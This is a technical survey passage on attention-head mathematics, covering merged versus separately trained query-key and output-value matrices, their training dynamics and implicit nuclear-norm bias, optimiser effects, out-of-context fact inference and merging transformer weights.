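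Later studies test directions by changing them. *Beyond Components* (2025) learned a separate weight for each singular direction of a model's QK and OV matrices. It found directions within one head that served different functions, so a whole head can be too coarse a unit for describing a circuit. It also rescaled OV directions related to gender.

The main objection is that singular directions are always perpendicular, while the features a model represents need not be. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score when the receiving token and the source token have features a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 0) respectively, and also when they have a′ = (0.6, 0.8) and b′ = (0, 1). Its QK matrix is a b^T + a′ b′^T. The top singular direction on the query side lies halfway between a and a′, and the second lies along their difference, so neither is a feature even though the decomposition is exact.

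In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when a head's singular vectors match features. Their theorem covers a head that should attend only when the receiving token contains one particular feature and the source token contains another. Training then produces a QK matrix of rank 1, whose singular directions are the two features, each multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that describes how all the features overlap. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the singular directions match the two features exactly.

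They also trained a small model that learned its features and one head together. It had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and the head had 20 pairs to detect. All 20 pairs lined up with singular directions. The relevant features had become nearly perpendicular, which reduced interference. When they froze the features and made them almost as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2, alignment remained fairly good, with an average cosine above 0.75.

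The true features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular directions match features, only a few terms of the sum above should explain why a head prefers one source. They examined heads in Pythia-160M that help choose the right name in sentences about two people. One to four terms were typically enough to account for how far the chosen source's score exceeded the average of the others. This count can exaggerate simplicity, because a few positive terms may reach the total while other large terms cancel. However, a separate measure of concentration supports the result. The terms became more concentrated during training, and the effect disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values.

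Several of the largest terms in Pythia came from the smallest singular values. A term also depends on how strongly x and y point along its two directions, so one with a small σ_k can still determine where a head attends. Conversely, vectors from actual text may barely point along a direction with a large σ_k. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the singular values of the queries and keys themselves fall quickly on Wikipedia text in Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama 3 8B. A head with a nearly full-rank QK matrix can therefore use few dimensions on actual text, and deleting the matrix's smallest singular values may remove some of those dimensions.

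## Training queries and keys separately or as one matrix

Even without weight decay, gradient descent on W_Q and W_K changes W_Q^T W_K differently than gradient descent on the product itself. Weight decay also acts differently on the two thin factors than on their product. Theorists often use the merged matrix because its equations are easier to solve, while standard transformers train the factors. In small models, this choice can determine whether learning happens all at once or in stages, and which of several equally good solutions training finds.

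### The two equations of motion

Write W for W_Q^T W_K and, as before, Z for the gradient of the loss with respect to W. In the limit of very small steps, a merged matrix changes at the rate −Z. With separate factors, W_Q changes at the rate −W_K Z^T and W_K at the rate −W_Q Z. By the product rule, W then changes at the rate

(−W_K Z^T)^T W_K + W_Q^T (−W_Q Z) = −(Z W_K^T W_K + W_Q^T W_Q Z).

The factors now multiply the gradient, so if both are zero, W doesn't move, however large Z is. Zero is therefore a stationary point for the factors even when the loss there is high.

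The formula becomes simpler when the factors are balanced. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) shows that balanced factors stay balanced and that how W changes then depends only on W and Z. In that case, W_K^T W_K is the square root of W^T W, and W_Q^T W_Q is the square root of W W^T. Let u_i and v_j be singular directions of W on the query and key sides, with singular values σ_i and σ_j. Separate training multiplies the part of the gradient that links u_i to v_j by σ_i + σ_j, so directions that already have large singular values grow faster.

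The effect can be seen with a single weight w = ab and the loss (w − s)²/2, where s is the target. If w is trained directly, it changes at the rate s − w. If a and b are trained separately, w changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − w), which equals 2w(s − w) when a = b. The table gives the time each version takes to get halfway to its target from w = 0.001, for the three target values used in the previous section.

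| Target s | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Separate | 3.5 | 6.2 | 13.2 |

A single merged number approaches every target at the same relative speed. The product of two separately trained factors hardly changes at first, then rises quickly, and reaches large targets well before small ones.

Learning speed also depends on the head basis. If ab = 1, then a² + b² is 2 when a = b = 1, but about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Two models with identical outputs can therefore learn at very different speeds.

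Gradient descent alone does not correct such an imbalance, because it obeys a conservation law, the cancellation behind the earlier result on weight decay. The rate of change of W_Q W_Q^T is

−(W_K Z^T W_Q^T + W_Q Z W_K^T).

Exchanging the roles of queries and keys gives the rate for W_K W_K^T, which contains the same two terms in the opposite order. The difference

W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T

therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. In the one-number example, a² − b² stays constant. For a GPT-2 head the difference is a symmetric 64 by 64 matrix, so the law fixes 2,080 separate numbers. Morrow proves it in this form and traces the idea to work from 2018 on the layers of deep linear networks.

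With rotary encoding, only part of the conservation law still holds. For each rotary plane, rescaling symmetry conserves one number, the squared norm of the plane's query rows minus that of its key rows.

### One abrupt drop or several

In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) worked out what these equations imply for in-context linear regression, the task from the section on head size. The vector w is again the prompt's hidden vector, the N examples are pairs (x_n, y_n) with y_n = w^T x_n, and x_q is the final input.

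Their model has one layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax and divides the scores by N. A head gives example n the weight x_q^T W x_n / N and multiplies its output y_n by a single trainable number v, the head's value weight. Adding up the examples gives

prediction = sum over heads of v x_q^T W β, where β = (y_1 x_1 + ... + y_N x_N)/N.

For a long prompt, β is close to Λw, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The prediction is then correct if the matrices vW add up to the inverse of Λ. This amounts to least-squares regression on the examples in the prompt.

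When queries and keys are merged into one matrix W, zero is still a resting point of training because v multiplies W. The only other resting points are the solutions with the lowest possible loss. Near zero, each W changes at a rate proportional to vΛ², so the single number v controls the growth of the whole matrix. While v is tiny, W and the loss barely change. Once v grows, W grows in every input direction together, and the loss falls in one abrupt drop. Zhang and colleagues derive the exact S-shaped curve for inputs that vary equally in all directions. The initial plateau lengthens only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, so each tenfold reduction in their size adds the same delay.

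When queries and keys are trained separately and d_head = 1, each head has one query row q and one key row k. The head contributes v (q^T x_q)(k^T β), a product of three trainable parts. With D-dimensional inputs and at least D heads, this model can represent the same solutions as the merged one, but its training has 2^D fixed points. Each fixed point corresponds to a different subset of the eigenvectors of Λ, which are the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently.

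When the weights start small, training visits only D + 1 of these points. It learns the direction with the largest variance first, then the second largest, and so on, generally using a new head for each. Early in a stage, q, k and v have the same size in the head that is learning, and that size grows at a rate proportional to λ² times the square of the size, where λ is the variance along the new direction. The time before the direction is learned is therefore proportional to 1/λ².

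This kind of growth also amplifies small differences in starting size. If two heads are learning the same direction and the first starts 20% larger, the first begins to grow very rapidly when the second has grown only sixfold. The first then removes the error that would have driven the second's growth.

In the main simulation, the inputs had four dimensions with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If all the directions started at the same size, the last would take 16 times as long as the first. A formula for the loss on each plateau agreed well with the simulations.

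| Directions learned | Loss with very long prompts | Loss with 31 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.14 |

On each plateau the model performs principal component regression. It projects x_q onto the directions it has learned and predicts from the projection alone. After two drops, for example, it predicts zero for any input that lies entirely along the third and fourth directions. After the last drop it matches the merged model, so the two versions differ in how they reach this solution and in what they can do if training stops early.

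*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* likewise finds that the input covariance determines the stages of training in a simplified linear transformer. It also finds conservation laws in this model.

The number of stages depends on head size as well as on whether queries and keys are trained separately. In a larger head, one value weight v controls several query-key pairs, so once v has grown for the first pair, the others train quickly. With eight input dimensions, Zhang and colleagues saw eight clear plateaus for heads of dimension one, four for dimension two and two for dimension four. If a head is as large as the input, training separate query and key matrices should produce only the initial plateau, much like training one merged matrix.

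Larger initial weights shortened every plateau, and at the largest scale both versions learned smoothly from the first step. Zhang and colleagues note that practical initialisations often fall between these extremes, so a language model need not show such clean steps. When they restored the softmax, merged weights still produced one drop, while separate rank-one heads still produced several.

### Which solution training prefers

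The regression models reach the same solution because the task has only one. When many QK matrices fit the training data, the two parameterisations can lead to different ones.

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, studied this choice for one softmax head that classifies sequences into two groups. They fixed the part of the model that turns the head's output into a prediction, and trained only the attention weights. In each sequence, one token is then the best to attend to. The head outputs a weighted average of tokens, so the loss keeps falling as the weight on the best token approaches one. That weight reaches one only in the limit of infinite score differences, so W grows without bound. They asked which direction it grows in.

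The solution resembles that of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible margin. Among all W that score the best token in every sequence at least 1 higher than any other token, training favours the direction of the smallest W. Size here means the Frobenius norm if W is trained as one matrix, or half the sum of the factors' squared norms if queries and keys are trained separately. As the argument about weight decay showed, minimising that sum is equivalent to minimising the nuclear norm of the product.

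A small example shows how the two ways of training differ. Suppose W is 2 by 2, and the training sequences require three of its entries to be at least 1 but don't constrain the fourth.

| | Rows of W | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Frobenius norm (merged) | (1, 1), (1, 0) | 1.73 | 2.24 | 2 |
| Smallest nuclear norm (separate) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

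The merged head favors no option in the untested case, while the separate head extends the pattern to it. Extending the pattern helps if it holds there and hurts otherwise.

Tarzanagh and colleagues proved the result for separate factors indirectly, by finding the lowest-loss weights under a limit on their norm and then letting the limit grow. The growing limit stands in for the growth of the weights during gradient descent. In their experiments, gradient descent on separate factors moved towards the nuclear-norm solution. For merged weights, they analysed gradient descent itself and found that it can settle on tokens that are only locally best.

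Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, then proved the nuclear-norm result for separate factors trained by gradient descent with very small steps. The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The loss is exponential, and the prediction part of the model is fixed.
- Each sequence has a single best token, all its other tokens are equally good, and some W separates the best tokens from the rest.
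- The direction of W, suitably normalised, converges.
- W_Q and W_K are diagonal, or their singular directions line up with the data from the start.

No ordinary training run meets all of these conditions. The preference also concerns the limit of very long training, whereas language model training usually stops while the loss is still falling. A matrix can also have low rank without being trained as separate factors. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that both solutions have rank at most the number of training sequences, so a merged matrix trained on a very small dataset has low rank too.

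### When merging changes the result

Many theoretical papers still merge the query and key matrices. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues on how much the choice can matter, but analyses a merged matrix. Whether merging is safe seems to depend on the amount of data and on what the theory is meant to predict.

Separate query and key matrices can generalise better than one merged matrix when training data is limited. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares the two forms in linear attention. When there were fewer training sequences than D², the number of entries in the merged matrix, the separate form reached a lower error on new data. With more sequences, the two forms learned similar matrices.

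Boncoraglio and colleagues found a larger advantage for factoring in their single-head softmax model. They trained factored and merged versions with weight decay, tuned separately for each. When the target matrix had a rank of 5% of the model's width, the factored version had a clearly lower test error at every dataset size they tried. In their theory, this advantage comes from the nuclear-norm penalty. For a target of very low rank p in d dimensions, the factored version needs on the order of dp examples, while the merged one needs on the order of d². With d = 100 and p = 5, and ignoring constants, that is 500 examples for the factored version and 10,000 for the merged one.

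The comparison also slightly favours the factored version because its query and key matrices are identical. Their product therefore can't have negative eigenvalues, and the target had none. The merged version had to learn this from the data. A head with different query and key matrices has no such restriction, so the advantage may be a different size in ordinary attention.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) presents a Bayesian theory that starts from random weights and predicts which attention patterns are most probable once the model has seen the training data, regardless of the path training takes. In this theory, merged and separate weights give the same initial probabilities over attention patterns if d_model is much larger than the sequence length, although the probabilities over the product W_Q^T W_K still differ. A merged model can then replace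 a separate one for studying where the head attends, but not for studying the weights themselves.

This is compatible with the staged learning that Zhang and colleagues found, which concerns the path of training in heads of dimension one. Lavie and colleagues also show that abrupt learning can have another cause. When they varied the number of training sequences in a task of copying the previous token, a merged softmax head acquired the copying pattern suddenly at about 300 sequences, while linear attention acquired it gradually.

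### Learning queries and keys faster

Factoring can also change how sharply a head attends, even if the loss ends up the same. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained four versions of a one-layer model, one for each combination of merged or factored query-key and output-value products. The models had to predict the next token from sequences in which some tokens identified the right answer and others were uninformative.

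All four versions brought the loss close to zero. But when both products were factored, the model often predicted correctly while paying little attention to the informative tokens. The two versions with a merged output-value matrix attended to those tokens much more strongly.

To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the attention by hand and trained only the output-value weights. The factored form reached almost zero loss with only 20% of the attention on informative tokens, which soon left little loss for sharper attention to reduce. The merged form learned more slowly, so the query-key weights could still reduce the loss by sharpening the attention.

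They then compared how fast the two products grow in a simplified model with merged matrices and tokens that don't overlap. Until attention saturates, the output-value weights grow like log t and the query-key weights grow like r (log t)², where r is the query-key learning rate divided by the output-value learning rate. In simulations, the loss approached zero at every ratio, but attention stayed nearly uniform at r = 0.01 and concentrated almost entirely on the informative tokens at r = 100.

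They used AdamW in their tests on real data and raised only the query-key learning rate. The last column gives the share of examples in which most of the attention fell on tokens that people had marked as relevant.

| Task | Increase in query-key rate | Test score | Examples with focused attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions | 20 times | 56.1 to 56.9 | 13% to 43% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 100 times | 92.4 to 93.4 | 42% to 77% |
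| HateXplain, hate-speech detection | 30 times | 55.7 to 56.9 | 0% to 44% |

These results support the claim that relative learning speed controls how focused attention becomes. They are only indirect evidence about factoring, because only the learning rate changed. Judging what a model relies on from its attention weights is also risky, because two models can perform almost equally well with very different attention.

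### Adam and the head basis

The conservation law and the equations above assume plain gradient descent. Adam and AdamW, the usual choices for language models, rescale each weight's gradient separately, which breaks the symmetry between head bases.

Suppose a head has d_head = 2 and the gradient for one column of W_Q is (2, 1). On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own size, so the step is proportional to (1, 1). If the head basis is rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates (2.12, −0.71), and Adam's step becomes proportional to (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the original basis. So two models with identical outputs move in different directions. Plain gradient descent would rotate the step along with the gradient, and their outputs would stay identical.

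Adam can also move weights along directions that don't affect the model's outputs. The gradient has no component in those directions, but Adam divides its entries by different numbers, which can introduce one. Morrow measured this in the small Shakespeare models described earlier, which he trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with AdamW.

Without weight decay, SGD kept the size of W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T nearly constant, as the law predicts. Weight decay slowly reduced it. The small drift without decay shrank at lower learning rates, which fits the algebra, since the terms proportional to the step size η cancel and only terms proportional to η² remain.

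AdamW did not conserve the difference. The queries grew relative to the keys in some heads and shrank relative to them in others, with the largest changes in the first layer. Morrow also calculated what share of each update lay in redundant directions. In a layer with H heads, about 1/(2H) of the directions in weight space are redundant, so a random update would have about that share. SGD's share stayed far below that, while AdamW's came close to it and reached it in some heads.

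This movement did no visible harm. In another run, Morrow rebalanced the factors every 200 steps without changing their product, choosing the balanced version closest to the current weights. AdamW unbalanced them again between resets, but the overall loss was the same as without rebalancing. AdamW also reduced the loss faster than SGD despite its redundant movement. The models were small, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drift matters in longer training.

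*Dead-Direction Conditioners* proposes correcting Adam for rotations of a head by measuring gradient sizes along the eigenvectors of W_Q W_Q^T + W_K W_K^T instead of along the stored coordinates. These eigenvectors rotate with the head, so rotated copies of a model take correspondingly rotated steps. In practice this symmetry is approximate, because software chooses the signs of eigenvectors arbitrarily. The method doesn't cover changes of basis that stretch some directions more than others.

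The reported gains are large. After many passes over the same 10 million tokens, a language model's validation loss exceeded its training loss by 0.67 with the correction and by 5.88 with AdamW. A vision transformer reached a validation loss of 1.71 instead of 2.12. However, the full method also corrects several other symmetries, including shifts of the output scores and rescalings between layers, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the gain came from the attention heads. Morrow's rebalancing test suggests it could be small.

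Muon needs no correction for rotations because it changes the singular values of an update but not the singular directions. Rotating the gradient therefore rotates the step in the same way.

This difference between optimisers affects whether individual coordinates in a head can have special roles. If a standard head starts with independent, normally distributed weights, those weights are equally likely in every rotated basis. If the optimiser also treats all rotations alike, as SGD and Muon do, training is equally likely to produce any rotated version of the final head. A coordinate can then have a special role only by chance in a particular run.

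Adam removes that guarantee, so the head's coordinates could become special, as those of the residual stream did in the experiment in the first section. Morrow's measurements show that AdamW moves the basis, but not that it aligns coordinates with recognisable features. The matching row norms that Kobayashi and colleagues found in Llama 2 don't show this either, because a balanced head has matching row norms in every rotated basis. A more direct test would compare the keys of a trained head with randomly rotated copies of them. If a few of the original coordinates were consistently more extreme than any in the copies, and the same happened in new training runs with Adam but not with SGD, the optimiser would be the likely cause.

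## Learning implied facts with separate or merged output and value weights

Training the value and output matrices separately or as one merged matrix can determine how a model answers questions that its training data left open. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small attention model both ways on facts about invented people. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices could infer facts that the data implied without stating.

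### The task and the two models

The task has 80 people in 20 groups of four. Everyone in a group lives in the same city and speaks that city's language. The training data includes the city of all 80 people but the language of only one person per group, and the model is tested on the languages of the other 60. For example, Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the training data includes the fact that Alice speaks French but not what Raul speaks, which the model has to predict.

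The prompt contains only a name, a relation ("lives in" or "speaks") and an end marker. Paris doesn't appear in the question about Raul, so any link between Paris and French has to come from the weights. Huang and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning.

Their model has one layer with a single head, linear attention and no MLP. Each token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The OV matrix is then simply a table of how much each token raises the score of each answer:

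score of answer a = sum over prompt tokens z of c_z W_OV(a, z),

where c_z is the attention weight on token z. Both versions train the query-key product as one matrix. They differ only in whether they train W_O and W_V separately or train W_OV directly.

Both d_model and d_head are 128, so the product W_O W_V in the separate version can equal any 128 by 128 matrix. The separate and merged versions can therefore represent the same functions, and any difference in their answers must come from training.

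Both versions reached zero training loss. The separate version also reached zero test loss, while the merged version failed the test. The merged version's OV matrix had zeros in every entry linking an unseen person (one whose language was missing from the data) to a language. In the separate version, those entries had much the same pattern as the entries for seen people.

### Two margin problems

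To explain the difference, Huang and colleagues first hold the attention fixed, so that the name and the relation always count equally. As with queries and keys in the previous section, the weights then keep growing, and the model's eventual answers depend on the direction of growth. This is the direction of the smallest W_OV that makes every training margin (the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one) at least 1. "Smallest" again refers to the Frobenius norm for the merged version and the nuclear norm for the separate one.

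Each nonzero entry adds to the squared Frobenius norm independently of the others. The training questions include where Raul lives, so Paris must outscore every other answer, including the languages. But no training question requires one language to outscore another for Raul. Setting all his language entries to zero therefore meets the training requirements and adds nothing to the norm, which leaves the 20 languages tied.

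The nuclear norm also depends on how similar the columns are. Raul's column already resembles Alice's in the city rows. Raising his entry for French makes the two columns more alike, which can reduce the sum of the singular values even though it increases the sum of squares.

### One seen person and three unseen people

Symmetry reduces the full problem to a very small one. Relabelling the groups turns one solution into another, and so does swapping two unseen people in the same group. Because the nuclear norm is convex, the average of all these solutions is also a solution, and it treats every group alike. What remains is a table with one column for each person in a group. The first row contains the margins of the right city over other cities, and the second contains the margins of the right language over other languages:

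(1, 1, 1, 1)
(1, g, g, g).

The data requires the five entries shown as 1 to be at least 1, and the best solution sets them to exactly 1. It leaves g free. The squares of the entries sum to 5 + 3g². For a matrix with two rows, the squared nuclear norm is this sum plus twice the product of the two singular values. The product is the square root of the determinant of the rows' Gram matrix, here √3 |1 − g|. So

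(nuclear norm)² = 5 + 3g² + 2√3 |1 − g|.

Setting the derivative to zero for g below 1 gives 6g = 2√3, or g = 1/√3.

| Language margin g for unseen people | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **2.24** | 2.91 |
| 0.58 | 2.45 | **2.73** |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The optimal value of g is therefore 0 for the merged version and 0.58 for the separate version. In the full problem with 20 groups, these singular values each occur 19 times, and the two relations add one more singular value of √20. The nuclear norm falls from 59.7 for the merged solution to 56.4 for the separate one, while the Frobenius norm rises from 10.7 to 11.6.

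Both solutions have the same rank, 2 in the small table and 39 in the full problem. The separate version fills in the missing entries because doing so lowers the nuclear norm. If at least half the people are seen, the rank does fall, because g reaches 1 and the two rows become identical. With one seen and one unseen person, the table is the 2 by 2 example from the previous section.

In general, the predicted language margin for unseen people is

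g = √(number seen / number unseen), or 1 if that is smaller.

Only the ratio matters, and a single seen person per group is enough to make g positive. Huang and colleagues suggest this explains why models learn such associations from few examples. With endless training, any positive margin is enough, but in a finite run its size matters. Suppose the weights follow the predicted direction and training stops when the smallest training margin is 10. The right language then gets about 94% of the probability for an unseen person if one person in four is seen, but only about 12% if one in a hundred is seen.

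### How a lesson about Alice reaches Raul

The equations of motion show how separate training transfers information between people. In the merged version, the entry of W_OV for French and Raul changes at the rate −Z(French, Raul), where Z is the gradient of the loss with respect to W_OV. Only questions about Raul contribute to this rate, and they lower his entries for all the languages together.

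With separate factors, W_OV changes at the rate

−(Z W_V^T W_V + W_O W_O^T Z).

In the first term, the entry for French and Raul is the sum, over all tokens p, of Z(French, p) times the dot product of p's value vector with Raul's. Learning the cities makes Alice's and Raul's value vectors point in similar directions, since both must produce the output Paris. Training on "Alice speaks French" then also raises the score of French for Raul.

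Huang and colleagues also solved the nuclear-norm problem numerically for 12 people in three groups, and the solution needed only three dimensions. The people's value vectors lay in a plane, and the vectors for the two relations were perpendicular to that plane and pointed in opposite directions. The sum of a person's vector and a relation's vector had a cosine above 0.9 with the right answer's vector.

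In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove that training aligns value vectors in a related model. They train a value matrix and then a later linear layer, which act much like W_V and W_O. If the shared facts appear often enough in the data, the cosine between the value vectors of two entities that share a fact approaches 1, and the model answers every held-out question correctly.

They also found that the order of training matters. A model that learned the shared facts first could transfer a further attribute from one entity to another. A model trained in the reverse order fitted the training data but could not make the transfer. Part of this asymmetry comes from how they set up the theory, because the second phase updates only the later layer and so can't bring value vectors together. But their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed qualitatively with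 the theory.

### Real and invented associations in language models

The nuclear-norm argument applies equally to true and false associations because it depends only on which facts occur together. Huang and colleagues therefore expected fine-tuned language models to learn both. They tested five models on 100 fictitious people in five groups. The training data included one fact about every person, but the associated second fact for only four of the 20 people in each group.

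The association between cities and their languages was real, and the other four were invented. In one, people living in Paris spoke Mandarin. The table gives the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates for unseen people, where 0 means the model ranked it first. A model that always ranked the five answers of the right type on top, but in random order, would score 2.

| Association | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 7B | Qwen 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
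|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and real language | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| City and wrong language | 0.19 | 1.33 | 4.55 | 2.10 | 1.18 |
| Country and programming language | 0.19 | 0.15 | 3.63 | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| Profession and disliked colour | 1.64 | 1.84 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Sport and music | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.63 |

The models learned both the real association and the invented ones, but they learned the invented ones much less reliably. Of the 20 results for invented associations, 17 are better than 2, some only slightly. The near-perfect results in the first row are weak evidence of learning from the four examples, because the models already knew which languages people speak in these cities.

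The scores are also somewhat optimistic because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and association, and reported the result from the one with the best test rank.

A second test used 500 real people from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. Half the people were seen. Average ranks ranged from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the ten sports. Llama's average rank of 2.29 had a standard error of 4.26, so it is hardly informative.

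These tests agree with the theory but provide no direct evidence about factoring. All five models have separate value and output matrices, and none has a merged counterpart for comparison. They also have many layers, MLPs and extensive earlier training, any of which could help them link two facts. Only the one-layer experiment isolates the effect of training W_O and W_V separately.

### Limits of the one-layer result

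Huang and colleagues prove more about merged weights than about separate ones. With fixed attention, they prove that any direction the merged weights converge to has the smallest possible Frobenius norm. For separate weights, they prove only that such a direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, and they conjecture that it is the global minimum. Their formula for the margin also needs a technical assumption to rule out other solutions.

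When attention is also trainable, the paper has a proof only for the merged version. If all of that model's OV entries start equal, and all of its attention weights start equal, it gives all 20 languages the same score for every unseen person throughout training. Its test loss therefore never falls below log 20 (about 3.0), the loss from guessing uniformly among the languages.

The experiments used AdamW, while the theory assumes plain gradient descent with very small steps. AdamW's weight decay also favours a small nuclear norm when the factors are separate, so the runs don't completely isolate gradient descent's own bias. At PyTorch's default setting, though, decay alone would shrink the weights by only about a tenth over the 20,000 steps.

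Heads too small for the theorem to apply can still pass the test. The theorem requires d_head to be at least the rank of the nuclear-norm solution. In another experiment, the data included the languages of three people in each group, which gives a solution of rank 20, and a head with d_head = 4 still passed.

The preference for a small nuclear norm may not be enough on harder tasks. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) studied questions that require combining two learned facts. As the datasets became more complex, the implicit effect of training was no longer enough, but smaller initial weights or added weight decay restored much of the performance on unseen combinations.

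The use of one-hot tokens probably matters most to whether the result applies to real models. One-hot vectors don't overlap, so in the merged version, training on a fact about Alice can't affect Raul's column. If their vectors overlapped, some of what the model learned about Alice would carry over to Raul even with a merged matrix. Language models also train their token embeddings, so the path from a name to an answer runs through W_OV W_E, which is still a product of trained matrices after W_O and W_V are merged. Merging W_O and W_V in a full language model might therefore do much less harm than it did here.

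Theorists are more directly affected, because many of their models use fixed tokens and a merged OV matrix. Huang and colleagues advise caution about merging the matrices when studying training, even though merging doesn't change what the model can express. A proof that a merged one-layer model can't generalise may not hold for the same model with separate output and value matrices.

The paper's own merged QK matrix is probably a safer simplification. The end marker is always the token that attends, so only one row of that matrix affects the output. A matrix with a single nonzero row has at most one nonzero singular value, so its nuclear and Frobenius norms are equal.

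## Averaging the weights of two separately trained transformers

Averaging the weights of two trained models produces one model that takes no more compute to run than either original. It works only if corresponding weights serve the same function in both models. This may not be true in attention heads, because each head has its own basis.

If a copy of an attention head has W_Q and W_K both negated, the minus signs cancel in W_Q^T W_K, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. But averaging the two heads' weights gives query and key matrices of zero, so the averaged head scores every source zero and spreads its attention evenly over the text. If the copy has W_V and W_O negated too, the averaged head outputs zero. Rotary encoding and query-key normalisation both permit these sign changes, so newer models that use them have the same problem.

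### The cross terms

Write Q_A and K_A for the query and key matrices of one head, and Q_B and K_B for those of another. Averaging them gives a head whose QK matrix is

¼ (Q_A + Q_B)^T (K_A + K_B) = ¼ (Q_A^T K_A + Q_B^T K_B) + ¼ (Q_A^T K_B + Q_B^T K_A).

The first bracket contributes only half the average of the two QK matrices. The other half has to come from the cross terms in the second bracket, which combine one head's queries with the other's keys and so depend on both heads' bases.

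Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, work out the case where the second head is a copy of the first in another basis. If M is the change of basis, the averaged head has the QK matrix

¼ W_Q^T (2I + M + M^-1) W_K.

Setting M = −I gives the negated copy, and the result is zero. For a random rotation, M and M^-1 are zero on average, which leaves about half the original matrix plus noise. Halving the scores 2, 1 and 0 changes the softmax weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the head attends less selectively. Rescaling can make it attend more selectively. If the copy's keys are 10 times larger and its queries 10 times smaller, the averaged scores are three times too large.

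The formula for two different heads can also be rearranged as

½ (Q_A^T K_A + Q_B^T K_B) − ¼ (Q_A − Q_B)^T (K_A − K_B).

The first term is the average of the two products, and the second is the error from averaging the factors instead of the products. The Frobenius norm of the error is at most an eighth of ||Q_A − Q_B||_F² + ||K_A − K_B||_F². Bringing the stored factors closer together, without changing what either head computes, therefore lowers this bound on the error.

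### Averaging the products

Averaging the QK matrices avoids the cross terms, but the result may not fit into one head. Two separately trained heads usually read different subspaces, so the average of their matrices can have rank 2 × d_head and need factors with twice the usual inner dimension. Keeping the original size means truncating the average to its d_head largest singular values. If the heads use perpendicular subspaces and all their singular values are equal, this truncation discards half the squared norm.

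Maurya and colleagues merge the products and then choose how many singular values to keep. Their method uses a small set of example inputs and works through the network in order, so that each merged component can compensate for errors in earlier ones. They combined 20 image classifiers, all fine-tuned from the same CLIP vision model with 64-dimensional heads.

| Method | Average accuracy on 20 tasks |
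|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 89.8% |
| Plain weight averaging | 61.1% |
| Merged products, rank 64 | 80.1% |
| Merged products, rank 128 | 81.0% |

Doubling the rank added only one point, presumably because all 20 models had inherited similar QK and OV matrices. Most of the gain over plain averaging came from working through the network in order. Merging products added a smaller, consistent gain. This is also a weak test of the basis problem because the models shared a starting point, and fine-tuning may hardly change a head's basis. For Llama 2, Maurya and colleagues merged only the OV products and treated W_Q and W_K separately, because no single QK matrix describes a rotary head.

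### The loss barrier

Researchers usually test whether two models can be averaged by measuring the loss along the straight line between their weights. Let θ_A and θ_B be the two complete sets of weights and L the loss. The loss barrier is the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)].

The term in brackets is the linear interpolation between the losses of the two endpoints. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected. In a language model, a blend whose loss is b above the interpolated loss has e^b times the corresponding perplexity, so a barrier of 0.4 multiplies perplexity by about 1.5 and a barrier of 4 multiplies it by about 55.

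For the negated head, the QK matrix at a fraction t of the way along the line is (1 − 2t)² times the original. Scores fall to a quarter of their original values at t = 0.25 and to zero at the midpoint. A high barrier can therefore separate two models that compute exactly the same function.

### Matching heads across models

Aligning two separately trained transformers involves the residual stream and the MLPs as well as the heads. A typical procedure that starts from only the weights has five steps.

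1. Find one rotation that brings model B's residual stream as close as possible to model A's, using all the matrices that read from the stream or write to it.
2. In each layer, compare every head i of model A with every head j of model B by the cost ||W_QK,i − W_QK,j||_F² + ||W_OV,i − W_OV,j||_F². This cost is the same in every head basis.
3. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. The Hungarian algorithm finds it without trying every order.
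4. Within each pair, change the basis of B's head to bring its stored factors close to A's.
5. Reorder the MLP neurons in a similar way.

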